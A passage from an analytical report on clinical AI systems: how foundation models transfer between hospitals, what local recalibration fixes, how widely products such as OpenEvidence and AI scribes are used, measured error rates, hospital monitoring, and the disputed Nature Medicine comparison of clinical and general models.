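Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) tested a much bigger move in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*. They took an open-weight model that Stanford had trained on the coded records of 2.57 million patients and applied it to patients at a children's hospital in Toronto (median age 7) and in the MIMIC-IV database from Boston (median age 56). They left the Stanford model unchanged and used local outcomes to train a simple predictor on top of it for eight tasks, such as predicting death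 in hospital and dangerously low blood sugar.

The model's average AUROC was 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston, compared with 0.855 and 0.807 for trees trained entirely on local data. These differences could be due to chance. When the team also continued the model's pretraining on local records, its averages rose to 0.901 and 0.848, and the differences became statistically significant. The trees still predicted long stays in Toronto better. The model was better calibrated than the trees at both sites, partly because of the local predictor on top of it.

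The model missed much of the record because its vocabulary lacked many local codes. It processed 51% fewer events in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston than models built there.

Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on MIMIC-III notes from the same Boston hospital. A version fine-tuned only on New York patients came within 0.004 to 0.018 AUROC of a version fine-tuned on the Boston notes at predicting readmission, death and length of stay. This is good evidence that the model ranks patients by risk about as well after a move between two academic hospitals. But the paper reports only AUROC for the Boston test, which doesn't measure whether the predicted risks match the actual rates. About 1.9% of the New York training notes came from patients who died in hospital, compared with 10.6% of the Boston notes, which came from intensive care, so the New York model's predicted risks of death would very probably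 be much too low in Boston.

### What local data can repair

The cheapest repair is to correct for how common the outcome is. If b is the outcome's rate in the training data, b′ its rate at the new hospital and p the model's prediction, the corrected risk p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

Guo and colleagues used a version of this formula to correct predictions from training sets in which half the patients had the outcome. With the death rates above, a New York prediction of 5% becomes about 24% in Boston. The correction needs just one local number, but it assumes that patients who die have similar records in both places, and that patients who survive do too. A hospital that doubts this assumption can fit a curve between predicted and actual rates, using a sample of local patients with known outcomes.

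Recalibration of this kind keeps patients in the same order of risk, so improving the ranking requires more training. Recalibration could make ClinicLLM's predicted risks at Hospital 4 match the observed rates, but only by giving nearly everyone the hospital's average risk.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold on site | Too many alerts or too many missed cases | About 100 known cases, to measure a 60% catch rate to within 10 points |
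| Correct for the outcome's rate | Risks that are all too high or all too low | The local rate |
| Fine-tune on local outcomes | Ranking and calibration | 3,451 notes helped ClinicLLM a little; Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters for Epic's sepsis model |
| Continue pretraining on local records | Unfamiliar codes and habits | Roughly 120,000 to 160,000 patients, without labels, to match a model built locally from scratch |

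Continued pretraining greatly reduces the number of labelled examples a hospital needs afterwards. In Guo and colleagues' study, 128 examples were then enough to match tree-based models trained on all the local data, but 64 of them had to be patients with the outcome. In the Toronto data, 216 of 37,960 children died in hospital, so collecting 64 deaths would take about 11,000 admissions.

Small hospitals are in the worst position because they tend to be poorly represented in the training data and have few cases of their own. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, which is about enough to set one threshold for both. By the time a hospital has enough cases to do more, clinical practice may have changed.

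Local training also makes it harder to verify a model's safety and performance. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second sepsis model, and each one that retrains it has a slightly different version. A good result from Emory's version is encouraging for a hospital in Ohio, but it doesn't establish how well the Ohio hospital's version works.

### Whether a bigger pool solves the problem

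Cosmos draws on more than 300 health systems, so a model trained on it has learned from many kinds of patients, coding habits and treatment policies, which should help it work at a new hospital. Guo and colleagues found that the Stanford model transferred better to Toronto and Boston than models from those two places transferred to each other. Stanford's data covered both adults and children but also included more patients, so variety may not fully explain the result.

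A model trained on pooled records learns about the average hospital unless the record reveals which kind of hospital it came from. Suppose patients with identical charts return 10% of the time at one hospital and 30% at another. If the two supply equal numbers of patients, the best single prediction is 20%, which is wrong at both. Curiosity might do better, because a long timeline contains clues to local habits, such as which tests doctors order routinely, but it isn't safe to assume that it does. ClinicLLM failed at Hospital 4 even though its pool included that hospital, because 98% of the fine-tuning notes came from elsewhere.

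To find out how well a model transfers, Epic could train one on 300 of the health systems, test it on the rest and report calibration for each of those separately. The published tests of the first Curiosity models did not separate the health systems in this way.

Even that test would cover only hospitals in Epic's network. TechTarget puts Epic's share of the US acute-care market at 42% in 2024, so most of the market uses other companies' software. A hospital using other software would have to translate its records into Curiosity's tokens and would probably lose some codes in the process. The Toronto results suggest that a model can still work despite such losses. Epic currently restricts these tools to contributors, so such a move is unlikely for now.

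Patients from outside the network are a more immediate concern because Epic hospitals see them every day. Someone who has just moved from a hospital on different software, or who avoids doctors, may have an almost empty timeline, and Curiosity's developers excluded patients with very few visits from the training data. The model may also treat a gap in the record as a sign of good health. A hospital could check for this error by comparing predicted and actual outcomes separately for new and long-standing patients.

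## How widely the products are used and what scale does to errors

A fault in a product that hundreds of health systems share can affect far more people before anyone notices it than a badly calibrated model at one hospital can. The harm depends on how often clinicians use the product, how often it makes serious errors and how many of those errors somebody catches.

### The reach of commercial and in-house systems

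*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice. Epic said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). But an Epic customer is usually a whole health system, and the company offers 120 AI features, so this figure doesn't show how many clinicians use any of them. More than 300 organisations were using Epic's chart summaries by August.

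Curiosity, the model Epic trained on patient records, has hardly reached clinics. Twenty organisations were validating it in August 2026, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. Clinicians had used another Cosmos-based tool, which finds patients similar to the one being treated, 25,000 times in a year.

OpenEvidence, which answers from medical literature, is much more widely used. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which draws on an NBC News report, puts its use at nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. At about 37,500 an hour, it passed the Cosmos tool's yearly total every 40 minutes. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026).

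OpenEvidence's core product is free to clinicians, and advertisements from drug and device companies pay for it. In December 2026 the company also offered to connect to any US health system's records without licence or integration fees, as Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*.

Companies such as Microsoft and Abridge sell ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A health system can give a scribe to its whole workforce in a day. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes a launch across an entire academic health system at once. Patients also have tools, including general chatbots and Epic's Ask Emmie, which answers health questions using the patient's record. Sutter Health was the first to introduce Ask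 Emmie, in March 2026.

Academic systems usually serve one health system. Stanford's ChatEHR lets staff ask questions about a patient's chart. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report 23,000 sessions in the three months after its launch to about 7,000 clinicians. Duke University's Scout does a similar job and gives a citation for each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) examine its use in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*.

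| System | Builder | Reach | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's chart summaries | Company | More than 300 organisations | August 2026 | Epic |
| OpenEvidence | Company | Nearly 27 million encounters | April 2026 | NBC News report |
| OpenEvidence | Company | 703,265 monthly users | June 2026 | Harvard-led study |
| ChatEHR's chat tool | Stanford | 1,075 trained users, 23,000 sessions | September to December 2025 | Stanford |
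| Scout | Duke | 2,635 users, 80,465 tasks | September 2025 to August 2026 | Duke |

Yeh and colleagues estimate that Scout's model fees for all 11 months came to about $131,000, so the price of models doesn't explain why Scout is small. Duke pays for OpenAI's models and supplies the software that searches the chart, so even this academic system depends partly on a company.

The number of users can be a poor guide to how much a product is used. The most active fifth of Scout's users ran 59% of its tasks. At Stanford Children's, 5% of another chatbot's users accounted for half of its conversations, according to the trade magazine 24x7. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, only 32% of clinicians used their scribe for more than half of their visits.

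### The arithmetic of harm

A simple formula gives the expected number of harms:

harms = N × p × m

The expected number of uncaught serious errors is N × p × m, where N is the number of uses, p is the share of uses with a serious error (one that could make a patient's care worse) and m is the share of those errors that nobody catches. Suppose clinicians use a product a million times a week, one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, and clinicians miss one in five of those errors. About 200 uncaught errors would then affect care each week. At ChatEHR's early rate of roughly 2,000 sessions a week, the same p and m would give one every two and a half weeks. Some uncaught errors do no damage, so the formula tends to overstate injuries.

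The share of errors that nobody catches depends on who is using the product. A doctor may notice that a suggested dose is ten times too high, but a patient at home may have no way to tell.

Developers often report that a test found no serious errors at all. If the true rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of n uses without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For large n the answer is close to

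p = 3/n

If a product is used 3,000 times without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about three divided by the number of uses. At a million uses a week, that would mean up to 1,000 serious errors weekly before anyone caught any. The real rate might be far lower, but 3,000 uses are too few to establish that.

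Stanford's pilot of the ChatEHR chat tool covered 3,000 sessions, according to the university's Shah Lab. Even if none of them had contained a serious error, about 23 of the 23,000 sessions after the launch could still have contained one.

The same rule applies to tests for invented content. Reviewers of Scout checked 187 claims and found no invented ones, so the true rate could be as high as one claim in 62. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, so the true rate could be as high as one reference in about 1,660. But the average answer had 33 references, so up to one answer in 50 could include a fabricated one. The study did not test whether the references supported the answers, which matters more to a doctor choosing a treatment.

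Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses would require about 300,000 uses with no serious errors. OpenEvidence handles that many encounters in eight hours, but someone would have to check the answers for errors.

### Measured errors in notes and summaries

The most detailed count of scribe errors comes from *One note in three* by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026). They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded the less important ones. Two models then tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that were not refuted appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

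One note listed half the patient's actual paracetamol dose. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied some missing details. If the invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The lead author lists an affiliation with a company, Composo, but the study did not test any of its authors' products.

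The measured error rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions to the reviewing model, the share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare two scribes using error rates from different studies.

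| Output | Who or what checked it | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 565 notes from three commercial scribes | AI models; clinicians checked samples | At least one verified error in 31.3% of notes |
| Summaries from ChatEHR | Automated comparison with the record | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary |
| 100 hospital-stay summaries in a Stanford pilot | Patients' own doctors | Omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20%, hallucinations in 2% |

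For ChatEHR, a hallucination is a statement that the record doesn't support, and an inaccuracy is one that the record contradicts. The average summary contained more than two of these errors, while doctors in the other pilot found hallucinations in only two of 100 summaries. Both the summaries and the reviewers differed, and software that checks every statement may flag trivial errors that a busy doctor ignores or misses.

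Doctors in the Stanford Medicine pilot reported no severe harm, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. But even if none of 100 summaries is severely harmful, the true rate of severe harm could be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so a fair estimate of a product's harm would subtract the errors that people make without it. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. If those figures are right, switching to the scribe increases the number of notes with hallucinations by 11 per 100.

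### Repeated mistakes and changing products

Errors vary more among doctors working independently than among doctors relying on the same product. Suppose two doctors, working independently, each miss a particular drug interaction 10% of the time. Both will miss it in only 1% of cases, so a second opinion is valuable. If both rely on the same product and it misses the interaction in 10% of cases, the second doctor may miss it whenever the first does.

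Asking a different model does not always correct an error, because models can make the same mistake. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 openly released models on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. All 34 got one question wrong, and 33 of them chose an answer that could lead to serious mismanagement. The study also grouped models in threes and took a majority vote. Without reference documents, all three models chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of questions on average.

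Wind and colleagues designed their study mainly to test whether greater accuracy makes a system safer. A radiologist labelled each answer option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The team tested every model in six set-ups. The last column counts harmful wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly.

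| Material given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Documents from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

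Moving from a single search to a multi-step search produced 21 more correct answers per 1,000 questions, but also seven more high-risk errors and 23 more confident harmful errors. The test had only 200 questions, so the increase in high-risk errors could be due to chance. Still, a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in confident harmful errors.

The set-up explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8%. The first figure probably exaggerates how much a hospital can gain by changing the set-up, because the radiologist wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers. The four set-ups without those explanations differed far less. The risk labels are also partly a matter of opinion, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on only about 60% of the high-risk ones. A multiple-choice test also can't measure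 how often harmful errors occur in a working hospital.

These results make frequent updates a particular concern, because a developer can change the model, the search method or both overnight. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence released three new models to US clinicians in September 2026. A run of 3,000 error-free uses of an earlier version is weak evidence about a new one, so the count for the rule of three largely has to start again.

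Customers may not know that a product has changed. Fox and colleagues could not find a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could identify the products only by date. They collected some notes in June and the rest in August.

### When clinicians stop checking

A doctor who has seen 200 good summaries has less reason to check the next one closely. Suppose an update halves the rate of serious errors, from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 2,000, but doctors come to trust the product and miss half of the errors instead of a fifth. At a million uses a week, the number of uncaught errors rises from 200 to 250 a week.

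It is hard to say how often this happens. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors a doctor would catch before signing a note, and Yeh and colleagues did not re-examine the accuracy of Scout's answers in routine use. Carra, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center*, point out that plans for controlling the risks rely largely on training users, and so depend on users' ability to spot subtle mistakes.

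In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task at Duke noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added the doses up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and most users probably could not have spotted the error, because seeing it required knowing the conventions of clinical notes.

Between 35% and 88% of the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence, depending on the specialty, fall outside their own field, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the Harvard-led study. A third of the questions are about treatment and only 13.9% about diagnosis, whereas most published tests cover diagnosis or exam questions. A doctor can open the cited paper, but the model may have misinterpreted it, or it may not apply to the patient.

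A model's confidence is little help in choosing which answers to check. In the radiology test, when models had only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. A warning threshold between these averages would miss many high-risk errors and flag many correct answers.

### What large deployments can detect

Scale also helps by making rare faults visible. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a pilot of 3,000 sessions has only a 26% chance of encountering it. A product with 27 million uses a month would produce about 2,700 cases a month, enough to identify which drug or type of patient triggers the fault. The developer can then correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with a mistaken belief held by thousands of doctors.

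Duke did this on a smaller scale. After finding the dose error, it told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. It first added the rule to the instructions for the discharge task, and eventually to those for every Scout answer.

Having many users helps expose errors only if someone recognises them. Duke found the dose problem by having clinicians evaluate the task before its clinical launch. During testing in May 2026, it found a second fault, which could in principle have let Scout answer without any supporting evidence. Neither discovery depended on a large number of users. A company with millions of users and few expert reviewers could miss an error that a careful hospital team would find.

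### How monitoring works and who sees the results

Stanford monitors whether ChatEHR is running properly, whether its output is accurate and whether it is useful. For automated tasks, such as screening patients for transfer, staff keep a set of cases with answers approved by clinicians and test the system on them again whenever the underlying model changes. This addresses the problem of updates, but only for tasks known in advance.

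Users of the chat tool can ask anything, so no fixed test can cover every question. Stanford instead sorts the logged questions by type, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and uses software to look for unsupported statements in summaries from a tenth of sessions. Ratings alone would miss many errors because doctors can't report mistakes they don't notice.

Duke logs each use of a saved Scout prompt with the answer, its citations and any feedback, so staff can trace which users a defect may have affected. Requirements increase as more people use a prompt. If only one person uses it, that person is responsible for checking every answer. A prompt shared by about six to 20 people needs at least 30 evaluated runs, although 30 runs without a serious error would still be consistent with a serious error rate as high as about 10%. A prompt approved for the whole health system gets continuing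 automated checks, and major findings go to the body that oversees it. By August 2026, only two of 752 saved prompts had completed system-wide approval.

These arrangements let a hospital's committees see the logs and errors, and both universities have published some of their results. Outsiders usually see less of a commercial product's monitoring. The Harvard-led study had unusual access, analysing 270 million OpenEvidence queries, and three of its authors work for the company. It describes what clinicians ask but does not assess whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients.

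Scribe companies have begun to publish evaluations of their own products, but Fox and colleagues found that none of the evaluations they cite included the full method. Epic reports that 68% of surveyed users said its visit summaries showed them information they would otherwise have missed when the summaries included notes from other organisations. That is a real benefit if the users are right, but the survey can't measure errors they didn't notice.

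Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital who uses OpenEvidence, told Spichak that medicine has no framework for continuing to compare specialised and general models after release. A doctor who gets a dangerous answer may have no way to find out whether other doctors have received the same one, unless the law requires the company to report the incident.

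## Why outsiders struggle to test commercial products

Independent researchers can put questions to a commercial product and check the replies, but what they learn depends on the access they have. In 2026, three teams compared AI answer services for doctors with general chatbots. One team typed its questions into the services' web pages and found the services worse than the chatbots. The other two used direct software connections, which the companies had to grant, and found the services better than the chatbots.

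### Levels of access

A tester with browser access types in a question and copies out the answer, as any user can. An application programming interface (API) lets the tester's software send thousands of questions and collect the answers. A vendor can also let outsiders run a model inside the vendor's system, on records that stay there. Testers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. If they also have the training data, they can look up what the model learned from.

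| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays uncertain | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | How good a few hundred answers were on a given date | The version, the hidden instructions and the search settings | UpToDate Expert AI; OpenEvidence for most users |
| API | Error rates over thousands of questions, and whether answers change with the wording | Whether users of the web page get the same answers | GPT, Claude and Gemini; OpenEvidence by agreement |
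| Use inside the vendor's system | Accuracy and calibration on real patients with known outcomes | Whatever the vendor doesn't let testers see | Curiosity, for approved researchers at Epic's customers |
| Downloadable weights | Results on private records, from a version that never changes | Whether the test questions were in the training data | Meditron, MedGemma |
| Weights and training data | Which test questions and which kinds of patients the training data contain | How the model will affect care | Lang1, for NYU Langone only |

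Time is the main limit on testing a product through the browser. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, a tester would need to ask about 3,000 questions without getting a serious error. At two minutes of typing and copying per question, that would take 100 hours, and the company might update the product in the meantime.

An API makes testing faster, but testers may still not know which version of a product they are using. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested OpenEvidence through its API. OpenEvidence had no version number, so they could identify it only as the version available on 15 June 2026.

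Even Meditron does not reach the last level, because its developers built it on Llama 2, and Meta has not released that model's training data. Nobody outside Meta can check whether that data included exam questions from MedQA.

A commercial answer service combines a model with other parts, such as search software and licensed journals, so outsiders could not reproduce its answers with the model's weights alone.

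### Two closed products and their terms

The companies behind OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI have not made public their systems' design, underlying models or training methods. OpenEvidence searches medical literature and writes an answer with references. It has content agreements with *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and investors valued it at $12 billion in early 2026, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, adds AI-written answers to UpToDate, a reference work that has been on sale for 30 years. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports that more than 3 million clinicians use UpToDate, but that figure includes everyone who uses the reference work, not just those who use the AI product.

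Independent evidence on both is limited. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found eleven peer-reviewed evaluations of OpenEvidence up to January 2026, three of which used it only as a comparator. The product did best on questions that guidelines answer directly, and its accuracy varied in complex cases.

The API terms that OpenEvidence (2024) issued in March 2024 contain no clause forbidding customers to publish benchmark results, as some software companies' terms do. But customers may not use the answers to develop competing AI models, try to discover how the system works, or send it identifiable patient information. A hospital that wanted to test the API on its own charts would therefore have to de-identify them first. The ban on developing competing models could also worry a university that builds medical models, because it could learn from a test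 what to improve in its own models, even without training on the answers.

Most outsiders can test a commercial product only through its web page. OpenEvidence's terms for clinicians, as updated in May 2025, allowed users to reach the service only through the company's interface, without scripts or bots (OpenEvidence, 2025). They also barred users from copying, distributing or publicly displaying its content except as the terms expressly allowed. A researcher could probably still test the product by hand, but publishing the full answers, which others would need to check the marking, looks riskier.

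### The *Nature Medicine* study

Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and others at NYU Langone and the University of Texas at Austin published the browser-based comparison in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI in the browser, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through APIs with web search on.

The team drew 500 questions at random from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The third test used 100 real queries that clinicians had entered into a private GPT chatbot at NYU Langone. The team added Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, to this test because clinicians see it routinely. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without being told which system had produced it.

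| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on all three tests, but by very different margins. OpenEvidence finished three questions behind Claude on MedQA, while the gap on HealthBench was more than 14 points.

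Timing may have widened both gaps. The published *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies, gives the dates of the tests. The team ran the general models in February 2026, but for the two public tests it seems to have kept answers collected from the clinical tools between September and November 2025. It tested the clinical tools again in February for the real queries, so that comparison is fairer.

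### What the 12 doctors agreed on

The doctors often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.10 and 0.20 across the four qualities. The team replied that 89% to 95% of ratings were within one point of each other. This is weak evidence of agreement on a four-point scale, because if nearly every rating is a 3 or a 4, almost any two will be within a point. Agreement was better on whether an answer was acceptable (rated 3 or 4), with roughly 78% to 92% of paired ratings matching.

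This much noise makes the score of any single answer unreliable, but it partly cancels out over each system's 300 ratings for each quality. Each of the 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The ranking for these 100 questions therefore looks reliable, although the difference between Claude and OpenEvidence was only 0.28 points.

Much of that difference may come from presentation. OpenEvidence scored 2.84 for clarity. It averaged about 3.37 on the other three qualities, much closer to the general models, if the overall score is a plain average. The team concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

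UpToDate's score depends heavily on how the doctors scored refusals. It declined to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 6% for Google's summary and 1% to 3% for the others. If every refusal got the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.68, level with the best general model. A reference tool arguably should refuse when its articles don't cover a question, since a doctor can then look elsewhere. But a tool that fails to answer nearly one question in five is less useful, and a single average doesn't show which of these views the scoring reflects.

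The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but with 100 questions it could have detected only a large one. Suppose one system gave a harmful answer to one question and another gave harmful answers to four others. Even if the two were equally safe, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 38% by a standard test.

A flag for harmful content may also miss important information that an answer leaves out. When the reviewers asked for an analysis of errors, the team sorted the doctors' written comments on low-scoring answers into categories. Twelve comments on OpenEvidence described a safety-critical omission, compared with two to four for each general model and three for UpToDate. These counts are weak evidence because the comments were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards, but they suggest that a finding of "no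 difference in harmful content" does not rule out a difference in safety-critical omissions.

### The reviewers' objections

The team first submitted the study on 1 December 2025 with only the two public tests. One anonymous reviewer thought revision alone could not fix its flaws. The reviewer was concerned about benchmark contamination, since the general models' training data may have included the public questions and their answers. The reviewer also objected that an OpenAI model had marked answers to OpenAI's own test, with another OpenAI model among the top scorers, and that no doctor had checked the marking.

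In response, the team added the 100 real queries. These had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. The general models still did better, which is good evidence that contamination did not produce the overall ranking, though it may still have inflated the scores on the public tests. The team also replaced the single marker with a majority vote of three models from different companies, and dropped its statistical comparison of the two groups of products. After a second round of review, the team agreed that the doctors' ratings were the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement.

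The team rejected one of the reviewer's suggestions, to match the length or format of the answers, because it considered a wordy or badly organised answer a real fault in a product. That is reasonable for a comparison of products, but it makes the study a poor guide to which system has the best medical information. It also weakens the blinding, since a doctor who uses OpenEvidence might recognise its layout.

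### The companies' objections

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company's public objections include contamination, HealthBench's scoring of style, and the late addition of the real queries. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce it, and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer.

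OpenEvidence's first two points repeat what the reviewers had said and are fair criticisms of the public tests. The third is weaker, because adding better evidence at a reviewer's request is how peer review should work. UpToDate's complaint about reproducibility is the hardest to answer. The university team published its scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, which came from clinicians at work, so outsiders cannot check whether the 100 queries were typical or whether the doctors marked the answers sensibly.

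OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer both use the kind of test they dispute. OpenEvidence announced in summer 2025 that its AI had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam. Three months after the *Nature Medicine* study appeared, the company promoted a perfect score on MedQA for its new Darwin model, as Bruce reports. Some of MedQA's answer keys are wrong, so a model with a perfect score on the original version would have answered those questions incorrectly. OpenEvidence may have used a corrected version. Wolters Kluwer lists the licensing exam and HealthBench among the standards it uses to check UpToDate Expert AI. Its *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care* also describes direct checks on whether answers match the company's clinical content and how the system handles uncertainty.

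OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for an API to power their own competing product, then published the paper after the company declined. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the university and the journal required. He did not comment further, so the public record doesn't establish what the researchers asked for or why.

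Whatever happened over the API, Oermann's group has a wider interest in the results, because it builds medical models, including Lang1, and the *Nature Medicine* paper suggests that hospitals develop models from their own data and use them alongside general ones. This is a reason for someone else to check the questions, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. The researchers' interests could have directly affected the 12 doctors' ratings only if the doctors recognised the products. Those interests could more plausibly have affected the results through the choice of questions, because people tend to ask a GPT chatbot the kind of question that it answers well.

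### HealthBench and tests written by a developer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, based on doctors' opinions, and a grading model checks which ones the reply meets. OpenEvidence complained that one of its answers scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. That criterion may be sensible if the user asked for an email, but it has little to do with medicine.

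A company that writes a test decides which qualities earn points, and it can train its later models towards those qualities without training on the test questions. The NYU results fit this concern, since GPT-5.2 led by 8.7 points on OpenAI's test but came second to Gemini on the other two. With only three general models in the comparison, this could be a coincidence. Such training also cannot explain why Gemini and Claude, which OpenAI did not build, beat the clinical tools so clearly.

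Grading by AI models adds another possible bias. Feng and colleagues had doctors compare pairs of answers from four systems, then had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Averaged over five qualities, the correlation between its ranking of the four systems and the doctors' was −0.2, meaning it put only about 40% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the doctors did. The figure was about 73% for Gemini and 63% for Claude. Combining all three judges gave only about 47%, so a panel does not necessarily correct one model's bias. The models usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best.

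AI graders do much better with a detailed checklist. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI grader to decide whether each answer included specific actions, such as ordering a urine test. Corrected for chance, the grader's agreement with three doctors was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, and the doctors' agreement with one another was 0.78. HealthBench also uses checklists, so its grader may be less of a problem than its criteria.

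### Two studies with the opposite result

OpenEvidence took part in Feng and colleagues' study, which appeared soon after the *Nature Medicine* paper. The questions were ones OpenEvidence's own users had submitted in one week of June 2026, and a model reworded each slightly to protect privacy. The 149 doctors in the study came from 36 states and judged questions in their own specialties. They saw two answers at a time, in identical formatting, and said which was better.

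The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, this was 24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% on accuracy, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and doctors tended to prefer longer ones, but OpenEvidence still led by 17 points when its answer was the shorter one.

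None of the researchers has an affiliation with OpenEvidence, and one of them ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. But the company helped to plan the data collection, emailed the survey to doctors and paid those who took part. Only 149 (1.2%) of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey, and they may not be typical. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among doctors with an account and by 22.6 points among those without one, so loyalty is unlikely to explain the whole result.

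Wu and colleagues built a safety test, NOHARM, from 100 cases in which a family doctor had asked a Stanford specialist for written advice. They added ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for how much they would help or harm the patient. The team counted how often a system's plan included a dangerous action or left out a vital one.

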